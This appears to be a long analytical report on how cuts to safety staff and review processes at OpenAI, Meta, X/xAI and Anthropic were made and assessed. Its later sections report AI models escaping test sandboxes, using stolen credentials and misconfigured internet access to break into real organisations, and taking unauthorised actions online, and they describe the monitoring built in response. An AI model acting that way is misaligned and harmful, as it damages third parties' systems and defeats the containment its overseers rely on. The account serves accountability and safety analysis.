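David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with its models, explained his resignation in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026, in an essay called "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He had spent three and a half years at the company, helped draft its Preparedness Framework and overseen the reports for 12 major launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*.

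Robinson criticised what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which it releases a system, watches for problems and strengthens the safeguards in response. He accepted that the company had "thrived by trial and error", but argued that the method makes some failures inevitable and that the failures grow with the models' abilities. He wanted AI developers to learn from nuclear plants and busy airports, which rely on "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning", as quoted in Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*. He wrote that an irreversible loss of control over AI would do far more harm than any single meltdown.

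Redundancy means that a second safeguard works when the first one fails. If two safeguards each fail independently once in a hundred times, both fail together once in ten thousand times. The second adds much less protection if the same wrong setting can switch off both. One of Robinson's examples was a model in training that got round the limits on its internet access. The monitoring system alerted staff but did not shut the model down automatically, as it should have done, according to Globes' *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר*. To OpenAI's credit, the alert worked, but it depended on somebody being there to act.

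The same reasoning applies to staff. A second group that checks an already tested model looks like duplicated work, which is the first thing a manager cuts when streamlining. Sometimes it is waste, and the manager can find out whether it is by looking at how often the second group caught something the first had missed.

The comparison with nuclear plants has limits. Reactors change slowly and engineers know much about how they fail, whereas an AI developer may not know what a new model can do until people use it. The AI industry has also learned much of what it knows about safeguards through trial and error. This works while mistakes are small enough to correct, so the disagreement is about how soon that will stop being true. Robinson thought it already had. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reports that he also wanted new research into whether models will make safe choices when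 nobody is watching. Experts from nuclear power can't supply that research.

OpenAI answered that it makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. It told Bloomberg that it was tightening the security of its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*. That week it had shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed the company's safety tests, which gives some support to its claim that it holds models back. But the reply was about models and safeguards, and Robinson had also asked whether safety staff had time to think. He said he could have stayed and fought for changes in staffing and culture, but his team was so busy with its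 current systems that it had little time for anything larger, according to Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate*, which draws on Business Insider's reporting.

If he is right, OpenAI's safety work grew faster than its safety team, which is the least visible kind of reduction. His testimony is good evidence of how the job felt, but it includes no staffing figures, and busy people in healthy organisations say similar things. The number of launches per safety employee in each year since 2023 would be a first step in checking his claim.

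### Three dismissals

Two days before Robinson's essay appeared, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Nobody presented this as a cut. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* traces the dismissals to a September article about OpenAI's Astra model, whose design reportedly made its reasoning harder for people to read. OpenAI suspected a leak. Its security team asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set messages to an outside safety researcher to disappear, according to The Wall Street Journal. A week later, OpenAI fired them in separate meetings held at the same hour.

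OpenAI says a thorough investigation found that the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It also refers to a "significant breach of trust" beyond the matters in an open letter they had published, but gives no details because it keeps employment matters private. It denies ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces the full statement, in which OpenAI also praises the researchers' work and promises to keep working with outside assessors.

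The researchers deny leaking anything and say they never received a written explanation. Korbak, who was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, says the company told him he was fired for the way he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni says OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, Wang says OpenAI told her she had accessed an executive's inbox, but that the company had given her this access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked. She says she opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it at once.

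Outsiders can't decide between these accounts without the investigation file. A company has to be able to dismiss people who leak its secrets, and disappearing messages to an outsider would worry most employers. But safety researchers talk to outsiders as part of their work, often on private channels, and a vague rule can make an ordinary conversation look like a breach afterwards. On 31 October, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers at OpenAI, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*.

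The effect of the dismissals on safety work doesn't depend on whether OpenAI dismissed a leaker or an inconvenient critic. According to a comment quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Korbak and Balesni were lead authors on an influential paper about reading the reasoning that models write out. Balesni was also working with other companies to keep that reasoning readable. OpenAI needed new people for this work on 2 October. The researchers also said that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. OpenAI could check this by comparing how many safety concerns its staff raised, and how often they consulted outside assessors, before and after the dismissals.

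There is a good case for an assessment after a loss like this, but it would have to work differently from one for a planned cut. An employer who suspects a leak may need to act the same day, and a written assessment beforehand could warn the suspect. Safety staff also shouldn't be impossible to dismiss. A sensible rule would not delay or block the dismissal, but would give the company perhaps two weeks afterwards to record which duties the person had, who has taken them over and which have stopped. Someone independent, who can read the file in confidence, should separately assess whether the dismissal was retaliation.

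The loss of an essential duty should trigger an assessment, however few people leave. Three departures are a tiny share of a company of OpenAI's size, so a rule based on headcount would miss them. If the baseline listed essential duties, such as serving as METR's technical contact, losing the only person doing one of them would require an assessment even if that person had resigned, as Robinson did.

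## Meta's replacement of human risk reviewers with automated review

OpenAI cited automation as a reason to spend less time testing each model. Meta has used automation to change who reviews its products before launch. Most of these products are ordinary software features, but some are AI products. Within months, Meta also cut the staff who had done the reviews.

### Review before 2025

For years, Meta's risk assessors had to approve a new feature before it could reach the company's billions of users. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, 2025), a report for the US broadcaster NPR, describes teams asking whether a feature could violate privacy, harm minors or help spread misleading or toxic content. People did almost all of this work. Meta judges its product teams partly on how quickly they launch, so the reviews gave the decision about risk to people whose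 job was not to launch products.

Meta's risk review process was slow. Michel Protti, the company's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, says Meta conducts tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year. Protti (2026) writes in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* that experts often spent hours gathering information and filling in standard forms before a review could start. Software can do that work with little danger, and it may leave the experts more time to think. It is harder to decide whether software should also determine which products an expert sees.

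### From questionnaire to launch

In May 2025, NPR reported on internal documents that described a plan to automate up to 90% of all risk assessments. An employee said the roll-out had been gathering pace through April and May. The new process had four steps:

1. The product team fills in a questionnaire about its project.
2. In most cases it immediately receives an automated decision, which lists the areas of risk and what the team must do about each.
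3. The team makes the necessary changes and verifies for itself that it has met the requirements.
4. The team launches the product, unless the project has gone to a person for manual review.

Manual review had been the default. Under the new process, it was for projects with new risks or whose teams wanted more feedback, and NPR reported that product teams would decide which projects got it. But Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, told IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, that people would handle any issue the automated review flagged and anything its rules didn't cover. Both accounts may be accurate if a project can reach a human reviewer by either route, but both routes depend heavily on what the product team notices and writes down.

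Sherman also disputed NPR's description of the system, saying, "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta." People write rules in advance, such as when a product must delete data, and the software applies them. The difference matters because an expert can read and correct a written rule, whereas a language model's judgement may change with the wording of a question. But written rules are little help with a product that the people who wrote them didn't anticipate, unless the software detects that the rules don't fit.

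Meta told NPR that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", although the documents showed that it was considering automation for AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Both can be true, because even sensitive areas include trivial changes, such as a new button colour in a teenager's account. But Meta then has to decide whether each project is low-risk before anyone has looked at it closely.

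### What the sorting rule can miss

Suppose a team builds a feature that suggests nearby people to follow. On the questionnaire, the team truthfully answers that the feature collects no new personal data, because the app already has everyone's location. The software classes the project as low-risk and requires a notice in the settings menu, which the team adds. Nobody has asked whether the feature will show teenagers to adult strangers who live nearby, which an experienced reviewer would probably have asked within minutes if the project had reached one.

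The size of this problem depends on how many of the risky products the rule sends to people. In a hypothetical year with 1,000 launches, 20 of them risky, a rule that sends 80% of the risky ones to people would give reviewers 16. The other four would launch without human review, however good the reviewers are. Meta's real volume is much larger, and at 20,000 launches the same rates would let 80 risky products skip human review.

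The old system wasn't necessarily safer, because hurried reviewers miss things too. If they looked at all 20 risky launches and caught 75%, they would stop 15. Under the new system they would have to catch 15 of the 16 they saw, or about 94%, to do equally well. They might manage this if they had far fewer cases and more time for each. The automated requirements might also make one of the other four launches safe, and then the reviewers would need to catch only 14, or about 88%. Meta's system could therefore be an improvement, but only if the sorting is good and the remaining reviewers get more time.

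A simple accuracy figure wouldn't show how many risky launches the rule misses. Suppose the rule sends 100 of the 1,000 launches to people, in line with the 90% plan, and passes the other 900, four of which are risky. Meta could truthfully say that 99.6% of its low-risk labels were correct, even though the rule had missed a fifth of the risky launches.

Automated review also tends to repeat its errors. Two human reviewers may overlook different things, but a badly worded question causes the same software error every time. The consistency that Meta values is therefore a serious weakness when a rule is wrong, although Meta can correct the rule once for every later launch if somebody discovers the fault.

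### Audits and objections

Meta told NPR that it audits automated decisions on projects that people haven't assessed, which is its main answer to this concern. In March 2026 Protti wrote that AI does "a first pass" in most cases, while experts check its accuracy and concentrate on new or serious problems. He also said the system can scan proposals and catch gaps in the code while engineers are still writing it. A human review just before launch might find the same fault only when it is much more expensive to fix.

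The value of the audits depends on how many launches the auditors check and how they choose them. If they picked 90 of the 900 automated launches at random, they would have about a two-in-three chance of picking none of the four risky ones. For a 95% chance of picking at least one, they would have to check slightly more than half of the 900, and they would still need to recognise the danger. They could do better with the same effort by checking a larger share of launches that involve minors, location data or AI, and a smaller random sample of the rest. Protti's article describes the checking but gives no sample size or error rate.

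The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025), which draws on a New York Times report, says that AI would review low-risk updates and people would audit them later. An audit after launch can improve the review rule for the next product, but people will already be using any faulty product the AI approved.

Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and have little incentive to put privacy first. He said some earlier self-assessments had turned into box-ticking and missed significant risks. He left before the new system existed and couldn't say how well it worked, but his point about incentives applies whenever the people who want to launch a product also describe its risks. The change reduced both the independence of the reviews and the number of reviewers.

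A former executive expected that faster launches with less scrutiny would create more risk, and an employee close to the reviews called the change "fairly irresponsible". Both spoke anonymously, and the employee may have had a job to protect. But Katie Harbath, who spent a decade working on public policy at Facebook, thought Meta would need more AI to work both quickly and well, but that people had to check it. Krieger thought some automation was reasonable but objected to taking it too far.

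EPIC, a US privacy campaign group, argues that AI can't accurately assess risks that depend on how people and technology interact. That is too sweeping, since some of those risks are familiar enough to write down. But one of EPIC's examples suggests a narrower and better argument. EPIC says Meta changed its limits on chatbots' sexual conversations with minors only after several news outlets reported on them. Software that checks products against a bad policy will approve a product that follows it. A human reviewer can question the policy, though people at Meta presumably approved this one.

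### The job cuts

In October 2025 Protti told Meta's risk staff that the company would cut some of their jobs. According to Molla's *Meta says it’s replacing jobs with tech in new round of layoffs*, he wrote that automation had produced "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes" and that Meta therefore needed fewer people in some areas. The memo gave no number. The Week and Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* both put the cut at more than 100 people, and insiders said most of them reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks. CPO Magazine adds that staff responsible for AI safety were among those affected, but this needs confirmation because the magazine dates the memo to 29 October, five days after The Week described it.

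A hundred people could be a small part of the risk organisation or most of its reviewers. Meta describes its product compliance and privacy team as "dozens of teams", which include technical staff as well as reviewers. The important number is how many qualified people remain for the difficult cases and the audits. If Meta dismissed the people best able to notice a sorting error, it weakened the safeguard it had offered its critics.

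The decision was explicit, since Protti announced it and gave a reason. His claim of better results implies that someone compared the old reviews with the new ones. If a written comparison exists and covers safety, Meta assessed the decision but kept the assessment internal. Otherwise, the decision was explicit but not assessed. Comparing compliance alone would not be enough, because a product can meet every written requirement and still be dangerous. The cuts also came only about six months after the roll-out began, which left little time for the later review that HSE recommends.

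Meta made deeper cuts in 2026, laying off 10% of its workforce in May, and called off planning for a second round in November (Paul, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI*, Reuters). In the most drastic scenarios, some teams would have shrunk by up to 60%. Meta can evidently plan a reduction in writing and then decide against it. It declined to say which units these scenarios involved, so the effect on the risk reviewers is unknown. Meta said it had asked some teams to study the possible impact of job cuts and redeployments beforehand, but it didn't say whether anyone studied the impact on safety.

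The same reorganisation may have given the remaining reviewers more work. In an early pilot, Meta replaced six-month planning cycles with four-week sprints, in which groups of two or three engineers and a designer built prototypes with AI tools. By June 2026, at least 11 units had adopted similar small groups. If these groups also release more products, the sorting rule will miss more dangerous ones, even if it is no worse than before.

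### The Federal Trade Commission's order

Unlike at most companies that build AI, a regulator has a legal right to examine part of this process at Meta. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has regulated how the company handles personal data under an order since 2012. In 2019 it accused Meta, then called Facebook, of violating that order. The settlement included a record $5 billion penalty and a stricter order, which the FTC issued in April 2020.

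The 2020 order requires Meta to conduct a privacy review of every new or modified product, service or practice before introducing it, according to the FTC's *Commission Order to Show Cause*. Meta must also document its decisions on reducing the risks. An FTC fact sheet adds that the written reviews go to an independent assessor and the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and to the FTC on request. Zuckerberg and designated compliance officers must certify every quarter that the privacy programme complies. A false certification exposes them to civil and criminal penalties, which gives Zuckerberg a strong personal reason to make sure that automated privacy reviews work. According to another FTC document, only a privacy committee of the board can remove the compliance officers, but that protection does not cover the reviewers who work under them.

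It is less clear whether an automated decision counts as a privacy review. According to the fact sheet, the company must "conduct and document" reviews. A completed questionnaire, a list of requirements and a record that the team met them might satisfy that wording, and could leave a better record than a meeting would. But a regulator could argue that a product hasn't been reviewed unless a person with relevant knowledge has considered it.

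The assessor is well placed to examine the change. Every two years it must assess the privacy programme using its own fact-gathering, sampling and testing. It also has access to the company's documentation of privacy decisions (FTC, 2019). It could have privacy experts re-review a sample of launches that the software had passed, without seeing the original result. It could also check whether products involved in privacy incidents had gone through human or automated review, since the company must report any incident that compromises the data of 500 or more users within 30 days of discovering it, according to a statement by the FTC chairman (FTC, 2019).

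The order is a weaker check on the job cuts. Meta could dismiss reviewers and wait up to two years for the next full assessment, although the assessor also briefs the board's privacy committee every quarter. The order covers privacy, so a feature that spreads falsehoods without misusing anyone's data would probably fall outside it. Outsiders may also learn little from the assessments. The assessor's first report, finished in 2021, went to the FTC, the Department of Justice and the board's privacy committee, according to Protti's *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* (2021). The order's terms have also been in dispute. The FTC's *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority* (2024) addressed Meta's legal objections to proceedings in which the FTC sought to change them.

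### Replacing the invented numbers

Meta has published similar comparisons for content moderation, the separate job of deciding which posts break its rules. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that in November 2026 Meta said its newer AI systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people when acting against violating posts and found 10% more actual violations. Staff had told the Guardian that the AI often misunderstood nuance, particularly in languages other than English. Both accounts may be right, because an average can improve while results in some languages get worse. Moderation is also easier to check than risk review, because people can appeal when Meta removes their posts, and there is no equivalent appeal when a dangerous product launches without a human review.

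For product reviews, a reader would need the following figures, ideally for the year before the change as well:

| Invented number | What Meta would need to publish |
|---|---|
| 1,000 launches | The yearly total, divided by subject and by automated or human review |
| 20 risky launches | A definition of "risky", the number reviewers found, and an estimate from random audits of how many they never saw |
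| 80% sent to people | The share of that combined total that the sorting rule sent to a reviewer |
| 75% caught under the old system | How many known dangers reviewers caught in tests before and after the change |
| Four without human review | The number of missed launches in each audit, the sample size, and how serious each one was |

Meta could get the fourth figure by planting faults in trial projects or by putting the same projects through both the old and new reviews. It would also have to say how many reviewers it has and how long they spend on each case, since the argument for automation depends on giving them more time.

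None of this would reveal an unreleased product, because readers need only totals and short descriptions of the serious misses. Meta's lawyers might still object that plaintiffs could use a published error rate against the company. Meta could instead give the privacy figures to the FTC's assessor confidentially, but it would need another outside reviewer for AI safety and the protection of young people.

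## X and xAI: cuts whose effects outsiders tried to measure

For Twitter, which Elon Musk renamed X in July 2023, there are figures from before and after a large cut, which the OpenAI and Meta cases lack. After Musk bought the company in October 2022, most of its employees resigned or lost their jobs. An Australian regulator then ordered it to state how many safety staff it had before the sale and seven months later, whereas Meta could decide for itself whether to publish how many reviewers it had left. Researchers had also been sampling Twitter's posts since before the sale.

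### The Australian notice

Australia's eSafety Commissioner can order an online service to explain how it is meeting the country's Basic Online Safety Expectations. On 21 June 2023 it sent X Corp. such an order, called a notice, about online hate. The notice covered the period from 24 January 2022 to 31 May 2023 and listed the kinds of staff that X had to count. eSafety's *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2024) gives the answers:

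| Staff | 27 October 2022 | 31 May 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and safety staff worldwide, including contractors | 4,062 | 2,849 | −30% |
| Engineers working on trust and safety | 279 | 55 | −80% |
| Content moderators employed by X | 107 | 51 | −52% |
| Content moderators on contract | 2,613 | 2,305 | −12% |
| Trust and safety staff in the Asia-Pacific region | 111 | 61 | −45% |
| Public policy staff | 68 | 15 | −78% |

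Julie Inman Grant, the commissioner and a former Twitter employee, said nobody had made these figures public before, according to the South China Morning Post's *Elon Musk's X tells watchdog it has shed 1,000 'safety' staff*.

The rows overlap, and X didn't explain how. It counted 111 trust and safety staff in the Asia-Pacific region before the sale but 2,053 content moderators there, so the 111 must exclude most of the moderators. Still, the cuts fell much harder on engineers than on the contractors who judge individual posts. The effects of losing engineers may take longer to appear, because the tools they built keep running until they need to be changed.

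The staffing figures were X's own, and it did not dispute them. eSafety ruled that the company had failed to comply with the notice, and X supplied some of the missing information after the deadline. The main disagreement was about harm. X said it had labelled more than 700,000 hateful posts and that labelled posts reached 81% fewer people. It also said it had no staff who worked only on hate before or after the sale, because a broader team covered the subject.

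X had also disbanded its Trust and Safety Council, a group of outside advisers, in December 2022 and did not replace it, although Musk had promised that a new council would meet before the company reinstated any banned accounts. X reinstated 6,103 accounts, apparently in Australia alone, including 194 that it had suspended for hateful conduct. It told eSafety that it had done a risk assessment on all reinstated accounts but had not watched them more closely afterwards. eSafety's summary records no comparable assessment of the staff cuts. Unless X made one privately, the cuts were an explicit decision made without an assessment.

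### Slower answers to users

The measured outcome most directly related to the staff cuts is the time X took to deal with reports of hateful conduct. The median rose from 10 hours to 12 for public posts, and from 16 to 28 for direct messages. X used no automated tools to find hate in direct messages, so it relied entirely on reports to find it there. The figure for direct messages may be unreliable. X identified only 18 hateful messages in the whole period, and if it received few reports about messages, a handful of slow cases could have moved the median.

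Even this result is hard to explain, because users were also filing reports at a faster rate. According to X's figures for Australia, they made about 865,000 reports of hateful conduct in the 277 days before the sale and about 830,000 in the 216 days after it. The daily rate rose 23%, from roughly 3,100 to 3,800, so a team of constant size might have slowed down too.

The two changes together also imply a longer queue. The number of reports waiting is roughly the number that arrive each hour multiplied by the average wait in hours. If the median wait for public posts is used as the average, the Australian queue grew by nearly half, from about 1,300 reports to 1,900, while the median wait rose by only a fifth. Queue length is a useful leading indicator, and X could have tracked its own every day.

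Faster answers aren't necessarily better ones. X judged that 0.86% of reports before the sale and 0.75% of those after it described a real breach of its policy. eSafety saw no significant difference in how X treated reports in the two periods. That counts somewhat in the company's favour, unless its judgements were already poor before the sale.

### Hate speech and fake accounts

Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2025), in *X under Musk's leadership*, collected English-language posts from 1 January 2022 to 9 June 2023, a period that ends with Musk's time as chief executive. They took posts containing slurs from randomly chosen five-minute intervals each day. They then used a Google program that scores toxicity to discard the milder posts and to help remove sexually explicit ones, which often used the same words without hostility. They read 100 posts from before this filtering, of which 44 were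 clearly harmful, and 100 that had passed it, of which 91 were. The final sample had about 3,000 hateful posts, which they compared with millions of posts containing the words "thing", "any" or "tell".

Hateful posts rose from an estimated average of 2,179 a week before the sale to 3,246 after it, or by about 50%. Ordinary posts rose by 8%, so hateful posts grew by about 38% relative to ordinary posts. The worst week came in April 2023, during a controversy over a beer advertisement featuring a transgender woman, but the rise was still 44% without it. Posts with transphobic slurs increased most, from 115 a week to 418.

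Total likes on hateful posts rose by 70%, mostly because there were more of these posts. The average likes per hateful post rose only from 2.4 to 2.7. The paper's comparison with ordinary posts is less reliable. It gives the growth in weekly likes on ordinary posts as 4% in one place and 24% in another, while its own totals imply 32%.

The researchers used likes because they had no view counts from before the sale. In data from 2023, posts with more likes generally had more views (a correlation of 0.61). Their result casts doubt on X's claim that fewer people were seeing hate, but it doesn't refute the company's 81% figure, which covers only posts that X had found and labelled. A staff shortage would matter most for the posts it never found.

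Musk had also promised to defeat spam bots. Hickey and colleagues looked for groups of accounts that posted the same strings of hashtags, shared the same posts or were active at the same times. They found no significant fall in these accounts' activity with any of the three methods. They also compared samples of only 100 accounts each from before and after the sale. Randomly chosen accounts looked more like bots after the sale, but the researchers found no significant rise when they gave more weight to the busiest accounts.

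The direction of the change in hate speech is more certain than its size. *Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots* (2023), an earlier study by three of the same researchers, found that hate speech roughly doubled just after the sale. The later paper attributes the difference mainly to leaving out a common insult about intelligence, because people often used it without attacking any group, and to a rise in hate that began before the sale. An outside expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain considered the later study more robust because it covers a longer period. A separate count by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, cited by eSafety, found that antisemitic posts in English rose by 106%.

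### Why the cause remains unclear

Hate speech started rising shortly before Musk took over, so the staff cuts can't have caused its start. Hickey and colleagues suggest that some users expected looser rules because Musk had announced them. Other things also changed after the sale. X let banned accounts return and, in April 2023, removed protections for transgender people from its hateful conduct policy. Many users left for other platforms, and the United States held midterm elections. The researchers had no access to X's internal procedures and make no claim about cause.

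Better data could separate some of these explanations. Suppose hateful posts had risen by 60% in languages where X dismissed half its moderators and by 45% in languages where it dismissed none. The new owner and policies affected everyone, so the gap of 15 percentage points would be a better estimate of the dismissals' effect than the full 60%. That estimate could still be wrong if speakers of different languages reacted differently to Musk. The comparison would need staffing figures for each language and posts in several languages, but eSafety asked for figures by region, and the researchers studied only English, which accounts for 31% of posts on X.

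Repeating the study for later years would also be difficult. X ended the researchers' access to its data during the study, which left them with a much smaller comparison sample for 2023. Cutting outsiders' access to data makes the effects of other cuts harder to measure.

### xAI's safety staff

In 2025 X became part of xAI, Musk's AI company, which makes the chatbot Grok. Musk's rocket company SpaceX announced in February 2026 that it was acquiring xAI, now called SpaceXAI. No regulator has published staffing figures for xAI like those for X, and there appears to be no public count of its safety staff.

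In February 2026 Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who led research and safety work, announced that he was leaving xAI. By then six of the twelve founders had left, according to Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026). *Is safety is 'dead' at xAI?* (Ha, 2026) reported that at least 11 engineers and two co-founders said that week that they were leaving. Some planned to start companies, so the number of departures is a poor measure of how much safety work xAI lost.

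The claims about the safety team itself come from two anonymous former employees. One told The Verge, in *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?*, that xAI had let the team go and had little or no process left for reviewing the safety of its models. The same report includes the remark "Safety is a dead org at xAI." The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* recounts a former employee's claim that Musk regarded safety measures as censorship and deliberately pushed for a less restricted model. At least one of the two had left before the February departures and may not have known the latest arrangements.

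Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, makes a related complaint under his own name in a California lawsuit against the company. He says he repeatedly told his supervisors that xAI was neglecting safety while it developed Grok. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports his claim that xAI dismissed him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety issues to its leaders. If the case leads to the disclosure of messages from that time, they could show what he warned about and who read the warnings.

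Musk said that some people had to go in a restructuring meant to "improve speed of execution". He responded to criticism about the safety team by saying that "everyone's job is safety", according to MEXC's *Everyone's job is safety* (2026). Engineers can reasonably share safety work, as the argument over OpenAI's dispersed teams showed, but somebody still has to design the dangerous-capability tests and have the authority to delay a launch, and Musk did not name anyone with those responsibilities in his reply.

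### The Grok images

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of X could post a photograph of a real person and have Grok undress them in it. Some of these people were children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a figure from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok produced at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse that spread on X. Computer Weekly reported that AI Forensics, a research group, studied images from 50,000 posts mentioning Grok between 25 December and 1 January and found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of the images. These counts show that the problem was large, but they don't include a comparable period before it began.

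X first responded publicly by saying that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. In January it said it had blocked Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, but only in places where this was illegal, according to Crowell & Moring's *UK regulators move to curb AI nudification tools*. Musk called British moves against the service "any excuse for censorship". Reuters later found that Grok still produced sexualised images of people even when told they had not consented, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*.

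Even if the former employees are right that xAI had dismissed its safety team, the images may have had a different cause. They also said Musk wanted fewer restrictions, and a fully staffed team might have changed little if it had no power to refuse. A dated record of the departures, the product decisions and any tests of the image feature would help distinguish the two explanations.

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X in January 2026. It is examining, among other things, whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes, according to SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026). An evaluated decision would involve a similar prior assessment, although Ofcom's rule applies to changes in the service and might not cover a cut in staff. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* gives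 the maximum fine as £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue. By October 2026 Ofcom had finished gathering evidence but had not decided whether X broke the law. The European Commission's investigation was also still open in December. Vergnolle argues that the EU's existing rules on systemic risks should have helped prevent the episode, and she sees the investigation as a test of whether regulators can enforce them.

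Ofcom's separate work on hate and terror content shows why response times aren't enough to judge moderation. X had promised to review reports from British users within 24 hours on average, and at least 85% within 48 hours. Its first quarterly figures met both targets, according to Ofcom (2026), but the regulator remained concerned about how effectively X removed illegal posts. Because a company can meet a deadline by making quick but wrong decisions, Ofcom is checking X's figures against its own tests.

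### Moderating posts and testing models

Moderating a platform is very different from testing a frontier model. Moderators handle a constant stream of posts, most of them already public, and a mistake about one post is usually small and easy to reverse. They receive thousands of reports a day, so a change in how quickly they respond can show within weeks. People who test a new model look for faults that may be rare and very serious, ideally before anyone uses it. A developer could halve its testing staff and see no measurable effect for a year, but that would be weak evidence that the cut was harmless.

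A model made the Grok images, but a social network displayed them. AI Forensics could study them because people used Grok in public posts. If a chatbot gives someone instructions for a weapon in a private conversation, outside researchers have nothing to sample, and the developer's logs may be the only record.

Staffing is easier to compare across the two kinds of work. eSafety learned that X had lost four-fifths of its safety engineers just by using its legal power to ask for staff numbers in each job category for two dates. An AI developer could answer the same questions about the people who test its models without revealing how the models work. A regulator could also ask how many hours testers spent on each model and how many tests were still waiting to be run. The answers would show the size of a cut, but not how many faults the missing testers would have found.

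## Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026: testing stopped and staff moved for safety reasons

The companies in the earlier cases cut safety work mainly to save time or money. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic stopped some of its safety tests because they had become dangerous. Its models had broken into real organisations' systems while taking them. The halt was still a cut, since outside testers lost access and time, but it probably made other people's computers safer while it lasted.

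### Tests that reached real targets

Testers give a model hacking exercises to find out whether it can carry out a cyberattack. They often use a version of the model without safeguards and run the exercises in a *sandbox*, a computing environment cut off from other systems. If the sandbox has a flaw that leaves other systems reachable, a capable model can attack them.

OpenAI's models escaped a sealed sandbox in July 2026 through an unknown vulnerability. They entered Hugging Face's systems using stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in its servers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

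Anthropic then began checking its own records on 23 July. It reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and announced on 30 July that Claude models had broken into three unnamed organisations. These models hadn't needed to escape. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a post dated 31 August, explains that someone had mistakenly left internet access open in an outside company's test environment, although Claude's instructions said it had no access. In one case the fictional target shared its name with a real website. Meta and Google later disclosed break-ins during their own cybersecurity tests.

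The earliest of Anthropic's incidents happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months, according to a letter to the company from the office of US Rep. Casar. The office also wrote that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic acknowledges that it had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the tests were over.

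Three incidents in 141,000 runs is one in 47,000, so testers who ran another 47,000 in the same conditions could expect about one more. But most of the runs probably had no route to the internet, so the rate in the environments that had one must have been much higher. If Anthropic had known which ones they were, it could have stopped only those, but until it had checked, stopping all the environments was safer.

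### The halt and the restart

Anthropic halted outside organisations' cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly halted its own. Its main reason was that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the setup of each test environment, when it needed several. It gave no dates for the halt, but the halt is very unlikely to have begun before the review started on 23 July. It was over by 31 August, so it lasted at most about five and a half weeks.

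During that time Anthropic built a program that watches for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. The program blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger sandboxes and searched the transcripts of recent ones. It found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox software to reach forbidden systems outside. It did find models exploiting configuration mistakes, but none of these led to harm beyond the sandbox.

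External tests resumed under new rules. Evaluators should cut off internet access by default, check the set-up before every evaluation and monitor each run live. Before starting, they should have the model try to escape under close supervision. They should also confirm that the exercise has a solution, because a model that can't complete a task tends to look for workarounds. A closed sandbox would not have prevented a separate incident, in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test and the model took unauthorised actions on the live internet.

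Anthropic didn't say what information it lost during the halt, and its post doesn't list the tests that outside groups postponed or abandoned. Internal testing resumed before outside testing, so there was probably a period when only Anthropic could test its new models for hacking ability. The halt therefore mainly reduced independent evidence. Postponing a test does little harm if the company also postpones the launch. Claude Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September, and outsiders who were due to test it may have had less time than they had planned for. A list of the affected models and tests, with the dates on which testers ran them, would settle this.

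The incidents also provided information that the ordinary tests had missed. In its later assessment, Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It has since added a test that imitates the July conditions by giving a model a wrongly configured hacking exercise that it can't solve within the rules.

### Moving engineers and processors

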